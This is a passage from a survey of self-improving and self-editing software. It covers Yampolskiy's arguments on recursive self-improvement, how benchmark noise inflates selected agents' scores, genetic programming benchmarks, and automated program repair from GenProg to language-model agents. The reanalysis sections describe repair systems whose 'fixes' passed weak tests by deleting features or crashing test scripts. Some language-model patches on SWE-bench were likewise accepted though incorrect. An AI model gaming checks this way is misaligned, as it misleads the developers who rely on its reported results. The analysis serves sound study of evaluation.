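Yampolskiy also reports a theorem by Matt Mahoney about programs that produce their own successors without outside input. The first program and the number n are enough to reconstruct the nth program, so the length of its shortest description grows no faster than log n. A million rewrites add only about 20 bits, apart from a fixed overhead. Yampolskiy concludes that such systems could gain very little knowledge in practice, but this doesn't follow for real agents, which can get information from outside by running tests or reading new data. Description length is also a poor measure of ability. A program that plays perfect chess by trying every line is short but too slow to use, and a rewrite that made it fast would be a huge improvement whatever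 its description length.

He also tries to prove that a program cannot become able to solve a new problem by rewriting itself. If a program could not solve a problem, but then rewrote itself and solved it, the rewriting would be part of the solution. The program could therefore solve the problem all along, which is a contradiction. The argument works only if "can solve" means "can solve eventually, including by modifying itself". It does not rule out a program that becomes faster, or one that solves more problems within a fixed time.

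The remaining arguments are conjectures:

- Harmless-looking bugs may build up over many rewrites until the system breaks down or misjudges its successors.
- A system may need more intelligence to understand itself than it has, and the gap may widen as it grows more complex. Yampolskiy calls this the Munchausen obstacle.
- Gains may shrink quickly. A program that optimises other programs might speed itself up by 20% on the first pass, 3% on the second and eventually nothing. These numbers are an illustration and not a measurement.
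- All self-improving systems that aim at superintelligence may converge on the same design. Yampolskiy heads this section "RSI Convergence Theorem", but his text presents the idea as a hypothesis and lists conditions under which it would fail.

### When tests replace proof

In a companion paper, *Analysis of Types of Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy describes two ways for a system to find improvements to itself. It can search all possible code for a provable improvement, which he considers infeasible in practice, or it can be competent enough to engineer and test its own replacement. Practical systems rely on testing. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, is named after Schmidhuber's design but uses benchmark scores to evaluate its rewrites.

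Replacing proofs with tests loses the guarantee that a result holds for everything the axioms describe, provided the axioms are true. It also loses the Gödel machine's check on how a rewrite affects all later rewrites, since a benchmark score measures only how well the new agent does on the benchmark. Schmidhuber's earlier success-story algorithm partly addressed this second problem by repeatedly checking the long-run rate of reward and undoing self-modifications that had not been followed by a higher rate. This is a sensible safeguard, but it still relies on past results.

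Tests are also noisy, and selecting the best score turns noise into apparent progress. Suppose a system produces 80 agents, each of which has a 50% chance of solving any task, and scores each one on 60 tasks. All attempts are independent. The standard error of one agent's score is

```
√(0.5 × 0.5 / 60)  =  0.065, or about 6.5 percentage points
```

The highest of 80 such scores is, on average, about 2.4 standard errors above the true rate. The agent with the top score will therefore score near 66%, even though it is no better than the others. A chart of the best score so far would also look like steady progress, rising from 50% for the first agent to about 60% after ten, 62% after twenty and 66% after eighty.

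Noise also hides real gains. An agent with a true success rate of 55% would outscore a given 50% agent on 60 tasks only about two times in three, and it would usually lose to the luckiest of 79 such agents.

Noise falls only with the square root of the number of tasks. With 600 tasks per agent, the standard error falls to 2 points and the best score expected from luck alone to about 55%, but this takes 48,000 task attempts in total instead of 4,800. Reducing the lucky gain to one point would take nearly 15,000 tasks per agent, or about 1.2 million attempts.

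Testing the winner on new tasks takes far fewer attempts. Its expected score on 60 new tasks is 50%, so 60 more attempts are enough to remove the illusion, though this score also has a standard error of 6.5 points. The new test corrects the reported score but not the choice of agent. Someone also has to write the new tasks, and they stop being a fresh test once the system uses them to choose among agents.

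Repeated runs on the same tasks help only with some of the noise. Let V be the variance in an agent's chance of success from task to task, W the average variance between runs on a single task, n the number of tasks and k the number of runs on each. Then

```
standard error  =  √((V + W/k) / n)
```

In the example, every task has the same 50% chance, so V is zero and ten runs per task reduce the standard error as much as using ten times as many tasks. If V were 0.15 and W were 0.10, going from one run per task to ten would reduce the standard error only from 6.5 points to 5.2.

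Testing in stages is a good compromise. The system could score all 80 agents on 60 tasks, then score the top eight on 600 new ones, for a total of 9,600 attempts. If the eight are equally good, luck would raise the winner's second-stage score by about 3 points. Testing the winner once more on new tasks would give an unbiased estimate.

Finding out whether one agent is better than another at improving agents takes far more task attempts than comparing the two agents' own scores. Running 80 descendants of each agent on 60 tasks takes 9,600 attempts, while running only the two agents on 60 tasks takes 120.

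## Benchmark experiments with genetic programming

For most of its history, GP had no common test of whether it could write ordinary programs. Researchers used toy problems or gave their systems a few instructions already suited to the task. *General Program Synthesis Benchmark Suite* (Helmuth and Spector, 2015) introduced 29 beginner programming exercises, now known as PSB1. A harder suite, PSB2, followed in 2021. Results on the two suites give a fairly clear record of which small programs GP can find and how often, but they don't measure whether it can build useful software.

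### The two benchmark suites

The PSB1 exercises vary a lot in difficulty. Number IO asks for the sum of two numbers, Mirror Image asks whether one list is the reverse of another, and Word Stats asks for a program that reads a file and prints the number of words of each length, the number of sentences and the average sentence length. The system gets example inputs with their correct outputs, usually 100 to 200 of them, but no description in English. A run succeeds only if its program passes all of these training cases and then all the cases in a hidden set, usually of 1,000 or 2,000.

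Helmuth and Spector used PushGP, which evolves programs in the stack language Push. Each run had a population of 1,000 programs and lasted at most 300 generations, which came to between 5 and 60 million program executions. They made 100 runs on each problem. With the best settings, PushGP solved 22 of the 29 problems at least once. It solved Number IO in 98 runs, Smallest (the least of four integers) in 81 and Mirror Image in 78. But on 12 of the 22 problems it succeeded in fewer than ten runs.

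In *PSB2*, Helmuth and Kelly (2021) collected 25 harder problems from coding-challenge sites and their own courses. Each run had 200 training cases and a budget of 60 million executions, with 2,000 hidden cases for testing. PushGP solved 13 of the problems, and about 10% of all runs succeeded.

| Successes in 100 runs | PSB2 problems |
|---|---|
| 50 to 60 | Substitution Cipher, Middle Character, Fuel Cost |
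| 25 to 31 | Twitter, Fizz Buzz |
| 1 to 8 | GCD, Paired Digits, Solve Boolean, Find Pair, Snow Day, Coin Sums, Basement, Camel Case |
| 0, but solved in other PushGP runs | Bouncing Balls, Dice Game, Indices of Substring, Leaders, Square Digits |
| 0, and still unsolved in 2021 | Bowling, Cut Vector, Luhn, Mastermind, Shopping List, Spin Words, Vector Distance |

The rates are low partly because Helmuth and Kelly left out any problem that PushGP solved more than 60% of the time. Some failures are still striking, such as Vector Distance, which requires only the straight-line distance between two points and takes a programmer a few lines.

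PushGP may still be able to solve a problem that has a zero in the table. A system with a 3% chance of success per run will fail all 100 runs about one time in twenty. Successes can also take a lot of computing. PushGP solved the Basement problem, which is to find the first position at which the running total of a list turns negative, in only one of 100 runs. At the average of 250 seconds per generation that Helmuth and Kelly report, a full run takes about 21 hours, so 100 runs take roughly 87 days of computing.

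### How lexicase selection works

Much of PushGP's success on PSB1 came from a different way of choosing parents. A tournament compares programs by one number, usually their total error, and so ignores which cases each program gets right. Lexicase selection instead chooses each parent as follows:

1. Start with the whole population, and shuffle the training cases.
2. Take the first case, and keep only the programs with the lowest error on it.
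3. Do the same with the next case, and continue until one program is left or the cases run out.
4. If several programs are left, choose one of them at random.

Every new choice of a parent starts with a new shuffle. Suppose the task is to find the absolute value of x, the correct answers for the four cases are 4, 1, 2 and 5, and the population contains these four programs:

| Program | Error at x = −4 | x = −1 | x = 2 | x = 5 | Total error |
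|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| x | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| −x | 0 | 0 | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| x² | 12 | 0 | 2 | 20 | 34 |

The constant 3 has the lowest total error, although it ignores the input. In a tournament between two different programs drawn at random, it wins half the time and −x wins one time in six. With three programs, −x can never win. Yet −x is correct for negative numbers and x for positive ones, and a correct solution, max(x, −x), contains both.

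Now suppose lexicase selection shuffles the cases into the order −1, −4, 2, 5. On the first case, −x and x² have zero error, so the other two programs drop out. On the second case, −x has an error of 0 and x² an error of 12, so −x becomes the parent. Over all possible orders, x is chosen 6 times in 12, −x 5 times and x² once. The constant 3 is never chosen, because it isn't the best program on any single case. The method's weakness is that it can discard a program that is nearly right on every case.

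Helmuth and Spector compared lexicase selection with tournament selection and implicit fitness sharing on all 29 problems, with the same population size and number of generations. Implicit fitness sharing is a tournament that gives extra credit for cases few other programs solve. Lexicase selection solved 22 problems, and the other two rules solved 13 each. Averaged over all the problems, 20% of lexicase runs succeeded, compared with 9% for ordinary tournaments and 12% for fitness sharing. Lexicase selection was significantly better than both other rules on eight problems, while fitness sharing was significantly better than both others on one.

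Helmuth and Kelly report that by 2021 the best PushGP results had reached 25 solved problems and the average had risen from 23 to 42 successes per 100 runs. (The average of 23 matches the 2015 data only if it covers 25 problems rather than 29.) On Vector Average, successes rose from 16 to 97. These results came from down-sampled lexicase selection, which scores each generation on a random sample of the training cases.

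Lexicase selection does not prevent evaluator overfitting and may make it worse. On Super Anagrams, all 14 programs that passed every training case failed the hidden test. The problem has a yes-or-no answer, so a program can easily be right for the wrong reasons. Most PSB2 solutions passed the hidden cases, but about a quarter of those for Twitter and a third of those for GCD failed.

### Which problems GP solves

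*Recent Developments in Program Synthesis with Evolutionary Algorithms* (Sobania, Schweim and Rothlauf, 2021) gathers the PSB1 results from 54 papers. Of these, 37 used stack-based GP (mostly PushGP), 12 used grammar-guided GP, mainly to evolve Python, and five used linear GP. Together, the papers report solutions to every problem except Collatz Numbers, Wallis Pi and Word Stats.

The three approaches have different weaknesses. Push programs nearly always run, but hardly anyone writes software in Push. Grammatical evolution, a common form of grammar-guided GP, stores a program as a list of numbers that select options from the grammar. If a rule has five options and the next number is 12, the remainder after dividing by 5 is 2, which selects the third option, counting from zero. Changing an early number can change what all the later ones mean, and a few small mutations often make a correct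 program invalid. In linear GP, a small edit can break the connection between an instruction and the register it needs. One system reduces this problem by giving each memory cell a binary label and using the cell whose label is the closest match.

Sobania and colleagues' main finding is that all three approaches do well when there is a simple mapping from input to output. One example is Smallest, which has a median success rate of 78%. Its correct output is always one of the four inputs, and each further input that a program correctly includes in its comparison raises the score. If the inputs are in random order and all different, a program that returns the first input is right a quarter of the time, one that returns the minimum of the first two is right half the time, and one that returns the minimum of the first three is right three quarters of the time.

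The Checksum problem requires a program to add up the character codes of a string, take the remainder after dividing by 64, add 32 and convert the result to a character. For the string "ProgSys", the total is 727, the remainder is 23, and 23 + 32 is 55, which is the code for "7". A program that gets the total right but lacks the later steps may score no better than one that does nothing useful, so the search has no gradual improvement in scores to follow. The median success rate is zero, although one result reached 56%. Sobania and colleagues doubt that an experienced programmer could work out the task from the examples alone, and they recommend rewarding correct intermediate steps.

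This tendency has clear exceptions. Small or Large needs no loop, but its median success rate is only 6%. A program must print "small" for numbers below 1,000, "large" for numbers from 2,000 up and nothing in between, and one with a slightly wrong threshold still passes nearly every case. Mirror Image requires comparing whole lists, but its median is 71.5%. Stack-based systems almost always solved it, while grammar-guided ones mostly failed. The shortest Push solution has only four instructions, so single instructions must perform most of the computation. Sobania and colleagues point out that a ready-made function for reversing a list would make the problem easy in Python too. Success rates from systems with different building blocks are therefore weak evidence of which search method is better.

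### Does crossover help?

If the building-block hypothesis is right, crossover should do better than random changes because it joins good parts from two parents. In 1997, Peter Angeline tested this with a "headless chicken" experiment, a control that Terry Jones had earlier used for genetic algorithms. Angeline compared ordinary crossover with a version that took the new subtree from a freshly generated random program instead of a second selected parent. On his test problems, the random version did about as well, and sometimes better. He concluded that subtree crossover behaves like a large mutation.

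Sean Luke and Lee Spector compared crossover with mutation the same year, on four problems and over a wide range of settings. They repeated the work in 1998 with three times as much data because the first study had statistical flaws. Crossover had an advantage under some settings, mainly with large populations, but the difference was surprisingly small. Angeline's result therefore shows that crossover's benefit is too small and too dependent on settings to explain why GP works, not that crossover is useless.

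In Helmuth and Kelly's 2021 experiments, PushGP used no crossover and produced every child with a single mutation operator, uniform mutation by addition and deletion. The operator inserts random instructions at scattered points in the program and then deletes others at random, so it can change a program in several places without replacing a large block. Sobania and colleagues report that it notably raised success rates on several PSB1 problems and became nearly standard in PushGP.

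Helmuth and Kelly also mention a hill-climbing method that was competitive with GP on PSB1 and also uses no crossover. It produced the only known solutions to Collatz Numbers, one of the three problems that no evolutionary system in the review had solved. The benchmarks support careful selection much more strongly than recombination.

### Koza's human-competitive results

John Koza preferred to measure GP against human engineers. By his criteria, a result is human-competitive if, for example, it matches or improves on a patented invention, or if a journal would publish it on its merits regardless of how it was produced. In a 2010 survey, he counted at least 76 such results from many research groups, including antennas, lenses, controllers and electrical circuits.

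One of the best-known benchmarks is a lowpass filter, a circuit that passes low frequencies and blocks high ones. Koza and his colleagues evolved one in the 1990s. Each evolved program was a tree of instructions for building a circuit, starting from little more than a signal source, a load and some wire. Some instructions turned a piece of wire into a capacitor or an inductor. Others split a wire or connected it to ground, and arithmetic subtrees set the size of each component. The evaluator simulated the circuit in SPICE, a standard circuit simulator, and computed its output at 101 frequencies. The output had to be close to one volt below 1,000 Hz and close to zero above 2,000 Hz. Fitness was the sum of the deviations from these targets, with deviations outside the permitted tolerance counting ten times as much.

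One run produced a ladder of inductors and capacitors in the same arrangement that George Campbell of AT&T had patented in 1917. Nobody had given the system a ladder to start from or told it how many components to use. But the problem suited GP well. A ladder with two rungs filters better than a ladder with one, so partial solutions earn partial credit, and the simulator measures something very close to the real goal, while most software has no evaluator this good.

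Rediscovering Campbell's filter shows that GP can reach a design that was once inventive. Koza and two colleagues went beyond rediscovery in later work on industrial controllers, for which they received a US patent in 2005. The run that produced their two patentable inventions took 28.8 days on a 1,000-node machine. Researchers still compete each year for the "Humies", awards for human-competitive results from any kind of evolutionary computation, and SIGEVOlution's *Volume 19, Issue 1* (2026) advertises $10,000 in prizes for 2026.

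### Has anyone evolved nontrivial software?

Yampolskiy (2018), in *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?*, claimed that nobody had evolved nontrivial software from scratch without human assistance. He counted a program as nontrivial if an average experienced programmer would need at least an hour to write it. "From scratch" excluded starting from an existing version of the program, although the new code could call existing libraries. He dismissed all the human-competitive results as optimisations.

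Yampolskiy's main example is a system called AI Programmer, which took 5,700 generations to evolve a program that printed "hi" followed by random characters. Evolving a program that printed "I love all humans" took more than six million. He concedes that it may be unfair to single out an unreviewed preprint. The choice is a bit unfair, since PushGP had produced much stronger results three years earlier.

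Those results don't refute his claim, though. Helmuth and Spector say that the PSB1 problems are not particularly challenging for skilled programmers, and most would take minutes. Word Stats, probably the closest to an hour's work, is one of the three problems that no evolutionary system in the 2021 review had solved.

PushGP also gets a good deal of human help. The experimenters choose the data types for each problem and supply likely constants, which for Fizz Buzz were "Fizz", "Buzz", "FizzBuzz", 0, 3 and 5. On X-Word Lines, where the program must produce text with a given number of words on each line, Helmuth and Spector found no solutions until they added error measures for the number of newlines and the number of words per line.

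Koza's filter gives a better reason to object to the word "optimisation", because the search chose the number, type and arrangement of the components, which is more than tuning an existing design. But a circuit isn't software, so this example doesn't refute Yampolskiy's claim either.

His claim that most improvements in the field come from more computing power, as one would expect from random search, is less well supported. Lexicase selection solved nine more PSB1 problems than tournament selection did, without a larger population or more generations. PushGP also doesn't behave much like random search on Number IO. The shortest known solution has five instructions, and there are over 7 billion programs of that length, but PushGP succeeded in 98 of 100 runs with at most 5 million program executions per run.

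GP researchers have partly answered the criticism that their benchmarks are toy problems. Sobania and colleagues argue that the tasks are about as complex as many functions in real software, because programmers try to keep functions short. This is a reasonable defence, but people must still decide which functions a program needs and how they fit together, and that work is a large part of the hour in Yampolskiy's definition.

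In his doctoral thesis, Helmuth (2015) looked forward to using GP to synthesise large pieces of software. In *The 2025 ACM GECCO Impact Award*, Helmuth and Spector (2026) count 26 of the 29 PSB1 problems as solved but say that current systems have trouble scaling to larger and more complex programs. They think GP needs better ways to evolve the modular, hierarchical structure that human programmers use. So Yampolskiy and the people who built the benchmarks mostly agree on the central fact.

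They differ more about the cause. Yampolskiy considers several explanations and settles on computational complexity, meaning that the search needs more computation than anyone has. Sobania and colleagues put more weight on programs being scored only on their final output. The two explanations overlap, because a search needs far more attempts when useful steps earn no credit. But the second suggests changing how programs are scored, not just adding computing power.

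### Where GP is still competitive

Helmuth and Spector see two possible roles for GP now that language models dominate program synthesis. It may suit tasks that are more natural to specify with examples than with a description, and it may find solutions unlike anything humans have written. Both advantages are plausible but have not been measured. *GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis* (2025), which compares the two directly on PSB2, is subtitled "No Clear Winners".

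The evidence is better for symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits a set of data. The search for x² + x + 1 from five points was a small example. Symbolic regression avoids most of the difficulties of the PSB problems because the programs are short and usually need no loops, all the values are numbers, and a nearly correct formula gets a nearly perfect score. *Probabilistic Lexicase Selection* (2023) describes lexicase selection as a state-of-the-art approach in both program synthesis and symbolic regression. In regression, two formulas rarely have exactly the same error on a case, so the first case would usually decide the selection on its own. The version for regression therefore keeps every program whose error is within a small margin of the best.

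In 2021, William La Cava and colleagues published SRBench, which compared 14 symbolic regression methods and seven machine-learning methods on 252 problems. On real-world data, the best performers combined evolutionary search with a separate step for fitting the constants, or with guidance from the programs' intermediate behaviour. Evolutionary and deep-learning methods did about equally well at recovering known equations from noisy data. Guilherme Aldeia and colleagues nearly doubled the number of methods in a 2025 update and found that no single algorithm was best on every dataset. GP is therefore still one of the stronger choices for finding a readable formula, though usually with a numerical optimiser to set the constants, because random mutation does this badly.

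## Evolving changes to existing software

Genetic programming has difficulty producing even a program that a programmer could write in an hour. Genetic improvement avoids most of that work by starting with existing software and searching for changes that improve it. Each candidate is a short list of edits, such as "delete statement 81" or "replace statement 81 with a copy of statement 44". The evaluator applies the edits to the original program, compiles the result and runs it. For bug repair, the score depends on how many tests the edited program passes. If the goal is to save time or energy, the score is the amount used, and the tests reject versions that no longer work.

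### Why working code shrinks the search

In a program with 100,000 statements, a single edit can delete any statement, insert a copy of any statement before any other, or replace any statement with a copy of another. That makes about 20 billion possible edits. If only 100 statements are suspect and only 1,000 are sensible to copy, about 200,000 edits remain, and a computer can test a substantial fraction of them. By comparison, writing even a 31-node tree from scratch meant choosing among more than 10²⁷ possibilities.

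The smaller search space helps only if it contains a solution. Copying code from the same program assumes that a program with a mistake in one place often handles a similar situation correctly elsewhere. A search that edits whole statements can't, for example, correct a wrong number inside a formula unless the program already contains a suitable statement elsewhere.

### A repair step by step

The best-known repair system of this kind is GenProg, which researchers at the Universities of Virginia and New Mexico developed. Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2012), in *GenProg*, describe how it repaired nullhttpd, a small web server. A request that sends data to the server also states how long the data are, and nullhttpd trusted that number. An attacker could state a negative length, overflow the server's memory and take control of it. GenProg dealt with the bug like this:

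1. **Write the tests.** Six tests make ordinary requests, which the server handles correctly. A seventh sends a published attack and then asks for the home page, which the crashed server cannot deliver.
2. **Locate suspect statements.** GenProg records which statements each test runs. Those that only the failing test runs get a weight of 1, those that passing tests also run get 0.01 or 0, and the rest get 0. Edits therefore concentrate on the code that receives data.
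3. **Borrow code.** A mutation deletes a suspect statement, swaps it with another, or inserts a copy of a statement from anywhere in the program. In nullhttpd, a routine in a different file already processed the same kind of data and checked the length.
4. **Test and select.** Each ordinary test is worth one point and the attack test is worth ten, so the original program scores 6 out of 16. A population of 40 variants evolves for up to ten generations, and the run stops when one passes everything.
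5. **Minimise the patch.** The winner usually carries many irrelevant changes. GenProg discards changes until removing any of the remaining ones would make a test fail.

The final patch was five lines long and sent the data to the routine with the length check. The server's developers instead added a check to the faulty function.

Another repair in the same paper was less satisfactory. PHP, an interpreter for a web programming language, had an overflow bug in its code for replacing one character in a text with a longer string. None of GenProg's three ordinary tests for PHP used that feature. GenProg's patch disabled single-character replacement, so PHP returned the text unchanged. Le Goues and colleagues consider this a legitimate response to a security hole but concede that disabling a feature could do harm in other settings.

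### Fifty-five of 105 bugs

Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues (2012), in *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair*, then tried GenProg on 105 defects from eight open-source C programs totaling 5.1 million lines of code. They found the defects by searching each program's history for changes that made it pass a test it had previously failed, so every defect was one that a developer had considered worth fixing.

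This version of GenProg stored each variant as a list of edits, because a population of complete program trees often didn't fit in memory. Crossover joined two parents' lists and dropped each edit with probability one half. The system also copied only statements whose variables were in scope at the destination. Fewer than 10% of variants then failed to compile, compared with 32% in earlier work. On the older benchmarks, it found repairs 68% more often than the previous version.

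Each defect got ten parallel runs on rented computers, and each run was limited to ten generations or 12 hours. GenProg reported repairs for 55 of the 105 defects. The experiment cost $403, or $7.32 per repair including failed searches, and a successful search took 96 minutes on average. The backup company Tarsnap had paid outside programmers an average of $17 for each non-trivial fix. The $7.32 excludes the work of writing the failing test and reviewing the patch.

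A "repair" here meant a patch that passed the tests. Le Goues and colleagues compared two patches in detail with the developers' fixes, but did not inspect all the patches by hand.

### The reanalysis

In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015), Qi, Long and colleagues downloaded and applied GenProg's patches, then compared the patched programs' outputs with the correct ones.

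| GenProg's results | Patches | Defects with at least one such patch |
|---|---|---|
| Reported as repairs | 414 | 55 |
| Correct output on every input in the test suite | 110 | 18 |
| Correct repair | 5 | 2 |

The steepest drop came from faults in the test set-up. PHP and the image library libtiff accounted for 45 of the 55 reported repairs. Of libtiff's 78 test scripts, 73 checked only that the program exited without reporting an error, whatever image it produced. PHP's test script was written in PHP, and GenProg's set-up ran it on the patched interpreter. A patch that crashed the interpreter could therefore crash the test script, and the set-up counted the crash as a pass.

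Of the 110 patches that did give correct outputs on the test inputs, 104 had the same effect as deleting one statement or block, or inserting one early exit. If a test exposed a bug in a feature and no other test needed that feature, removing the feature was enough to pass the tests. One libtiff patch deleted a faulty overflow check, which reopened an old security hole. A patch for the compression tool gzip left it unable to decompress non-empty files.

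Deleting code is occasionally the right fix. One of the two correctly repaired defects was a bug in how Python read two-digit years, and the developers also fixed it by removing code. To test how well deletion alone would work, Qi and colleagues built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. It passed the corrected tests on 27 defects and repaired three correctly, slightly more than GenProg on both counts.

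Better tests did not lead GenProg to correct patches. Qi and colleagues corrected the scripts, added tests that exposed the bad patches, and reran the searches that had produced them. GenProg found new patches for two defects, both wrong, and after they added two more tests it found none. Part of the reason is that GenProg's search space leaves out many correct patches. The search space of a later system, SPR, contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, and only three of those patches were also in GenProg's.

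The score also guided the search poorly. Most of the defects had a single failing test, so there was no score between the unpatched program's and a perfect one. RSRepair, which replaced evolution with random search, reportedly found patches in fewer trials than GenProg.

### The reply from GenProg's developers

GenProg's developers do not seem to have published a point-by-point rebuttal. The nearest thing is a 2015 paper by Le Goues, Holtschulte and colleagues, *The ManyBugs and IntroClass Benchmarks for Automated Repair of C Programs*, which expands the 105 defects to 185 and tightens the checks on them. Le Goues and colleagues thank Martin Rinard, one of Qi's co-authors, for identifying and correcting problems in the defect set. They acknowledge that the programs' own tests may hide degenerate behaviour and urge researchers to judge patch quality by several kinds of evidence. They still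 count a patch as a repair if it passes the tests, and on that basis GenProg repaired 90 of the 185 defects.

The same paper has some evidence for evolution. On 845 faulty programs by beginning students, GenProg found patches for 292 and a reimplementation of RSRepair found patches for 212. Le Goues and colleagues suggest that these small programs more often need several edits at once. But GenProg could run for 100 generations of 40 candidates, while each random search tried only 400 candidates, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of evolution.

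The reanalysis has held up well. Durieux, Martinez and colleagues found a similar problem in Java in *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs* (2015). They inspected 84 patches by hand and concluded that the repair systems had correctly fixed only nine bugs. In 2025 the software-testing conference ISSTA honoured Qi and colleagues' paper as one of its most influential. The GenProg project page, squaresLab's *Evolutionary Program Repair*, still gave the figure of 55 out of 105 in September 2025, with no mention of the dispute. That figure is an accurate count of the defects for which a patch passed the 2012 tests, but it is a poor measure of how many bugs GenProg can fix.

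### How often random edits do no visible harm

In *Software Mutational Robustness* (2014), Eric Schulte and colleagues measured how often programs still pass their tests after a random edit. They deleted, copied and swapped statements or machine instructions in 22 programs, 14 of them production software. They edited only code that the tests run, because the tests can't detect changes elsewhere. On average, about 37% of single edits left the program passing all its tests. For the least tolerant program, the figure was about a fifth.

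Neutral edits let a search move between programs of equal fitness. When 37% of edits are neutral, the search needs fewer than three attempts on average to find one.

Schulte and colleagues concluded that software is inherently robust to edits. Programs contain redundant checks and operations whose order doesn't matter, and an error can vanish before it reaches the output, as in Langdon's information-loss argument. The Schulte group's best evidence comes from small sorting programs, which tolerated many edits even though the tests covered all of their code.

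In mutation testing, programmers plant errors to see whether the tests catch them, and a surviving edit is usually taken as a sign of weak tests. An edit could ruin the image and still pass the libtiff scripts. The survival rate alone can't separate harmless edits from undetected damage. Someone has to examine the surviving edits or run them on new tests, and the answer will differ between a sorting routine and a web server.

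### Making software faster

Speed is often an easier target than repair because every small saving improves the score. Langdon and Mark Harman's *Optimizing Existing Software with Genetic Programming* (2015) describes the best-known result, their work on Bowtie2, a C++ program of about 50,000 lines that matches short DNA fragments to their place in a reference genome.

Langdon and Harman's system evolved lists of edits to the DNA-matching program Bowtie2. Each edit deleted a line, replaced it with another line from the program, or inserted a copy of an existing line. The system ran each version on human DNA from the public 1000 Genomes Project, then scored it on the quality of its matches and on how many lines of code it executed, a steadier measure than clock time. After Langdon and Harman removed the edits that made no difference, seven changed lines remained. On average, the new version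 ran 70 times faster than the original on DNA of this kind, and its matches were slightly better.

The factor of 70 depends heavily on the data. The search tuned Bowtie2 for short human sequences from one type of scanner, while the original has to serve many users with different needs. In 2013, Langdon also compared the speed of several tools on other short sequences. The evolved version was more than four times as fast as BWA, a widely used alternative, but the original Bowtie2 was also faster than BWA. The evolved version's gain over the original on those data was therefore smaller than its gain over BWA, and probably far below 70-fold.

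Bowtie2 also suited the method unusually well. Match quality is a number that closely reflects what users want, so the evaluator could detect slightly worse answers as well as crashes. The evolved program sometimes gives different answers from the original, which would be unacceptable in software that needs exact results.

### Use in industry

Janus Manager, a scheduling system at a rehabilitation centre in Iceland, ran evolutionary repair daily. During the day, it recorded the inputs that caused errors. After the last user logged out, it turned those inputs into tests and searched for patches, which a developer could review in the morning. Saemundur Haraldsson and colleagues reported in 2017 that it had fixed 22 bugs in just over six months. All of them had raised an explicit error, so the system didn't have to detect wrong answers that looked normal.

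Facebook, now Meta, described a much larger system called SapFix in 2019, and Harman was among its developers. An automated testing tool looked for crashes in the company's apps, and SapFix proposed repairs. It could undo a recent change, apply a template based on engineers' past fixes, or, if no template worked, try small mutations near the crash. SapFix then tested the patch and sent it to an engineer for approval. Facebook used it on six systems, each with tens of millions of lines of code. Because random mutation was the fallback, the deployment is only weak evidence for evolutionary search, but it is better evidence for repairing narrow types of bugs using past human fixes and a human reviewer.

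### What language models changed

Research had already shown that past human fixes are useful. Qi and colleagues report that Prophet, which learned from developers' earlier patches what kinds of changes tend to be right, correctly repaired 14 of the 105 defects used to test GenProg. Language models draw on far more human code and can write a new statement instead of copying one from elsewhere in the program.

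In 2023, Xia and Zhang published a paper on repair with ChatGPT subtitled "Fixing 162 out of 337 bugs for $0.42 each", echoing GenProg's subtitle. They counted only patches judged correct, whereas GenProg's count included any patch that passed the tests. ChatGPT received the failing test and its error message, proposed a patch, and tried again with feedback when the patch failed. The bugs came from Defects4J, a public collection of Java bugs. Their human fixes may well have been in the model's training data, so the result probably overstates how well the method would work on new bugs.

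Early results from using language models in genetic improvement were more mixed. In 2023, Alexander Brownlee and colleagues let a language model propose some of the edits to a Java video library. With the model's edits, up to 75% more patches passed the tests than with ordinary random insertions, but the patches were less varied, and the ordinary method found the largest speed-up. By 2025, language models were also optimising code at industrial scale, as when Google used AlphaEvolve on its own software.

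In 2025, Meta engineers described a repair agent, built on the company's Llama models, that reads code, edits it and reruns failing tests. Over three months, about a quarter of the fixes it generated went into Meta's code after human review.

Weak tests remain a problem with these stronger systems. In 2025 Wang, Pradel and Liu examined patches by three leading systems on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems reported by users of Python projects. Of the patches the benchmark accepted, 7.8% failed tests that the projects' developers had already written but the benchmark did not run. Nearly 30% behaved differently from the human fix on at least one input, though not every difference was an error. These patches are far better than GenProg's, but the benchmark still counts some incorrect ones as correct.

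## Case histories of self-modifying programs before language models

Genetic improvement edits a program but leaves its own search procedure unchanged. A few older systems allowed more to change. Douglas Lenat's EURISKO could edit the rules that guided its own search. In the digital worlds Tierra and Avida, most programs contain the code that copies them, so a mutation can alter how they reproduce.

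### AM, the forerunner

EURISKO grew out of AM, Lenat's doctoral project at Stanford. AM explored elementary mathematics by defining concepts and making conjectures, but it could not prove anything. According to *AM article for AI Handbook* (Lenat, 1979), AM started with 115 concepts, mostly from set theory, each stored as a record with slots for details such as its definition, examples and generalisations. More than 200 heuristics, or if-then rules of thumb, proposed tasks such as "fill in examples of primes" and attached reasons to them. AM rated each task by its reasons and worked on the highest-rated one.

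One heuristic was to generalise any test that very few things pass. AM found few examples of equal sets, so it loosened the test for equality, and one of the results was "has the same length as", a first step towards numbers. Using other heuristics, it went from multiplication to divisors, and then to the numbers with only two divisors, the primes. In a couple of hours, AM defined about 300 new concepts, half of them well known in mathematics.

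*Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), which draws on interviews with Lenat, reports that the share of AM's concepts that were worthwhile later fell from 62.5% to less than 10%. AM had begun to define things like numbers that are both odd and even. Lenat suspected that heuristics written for sets no longer suited number theory. He added some new heuristics by hand, but they raised the share only slightly.

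### Heuristics that edit heuristics

Lenat began EURISKO in 1976 to build a program that could find new heuristics itself. He stored each heuristic in the same kind of record as any other concept, so a heuristic that worked on concepts could also work on heuristics (*EURISKO*, 1983).

EURISKO had a heuristic for generalising anything that had often succeeded, and in one case it applied this to another heuristic, H12, which had a good record. H12 had a quick test of whether it might be relevant to a task, with conditions joined by AND. EURISKO made a copy that used OR instead. The copy passed the quick test much more often but was truly relevant no more often than H12. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One was never to replace AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions, and another was never to generalise the quick test. Most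 of the new heuristics were bound to be too sweeping, so EURISKO followed each one only some of the time and recorded the results. The first and a variant of the second became permanent.

EURISKO recorded credit as a number from 0 to 1,000, called worth. A record could have two such numbers, one for the thing it described and one for the record's own usefulness to EURISKO. In a war game that EURISKO worked on, both numbers for energy guns started at 500. In simulated battles, enough armour made a ship immune to energy guns, and their worth as weapons fell to 100. The record's own worth fell only to 400, after EURISKO had spent time comparing energy guns with other weapons and learned little. Each record also named the person or heuristic that had created it.

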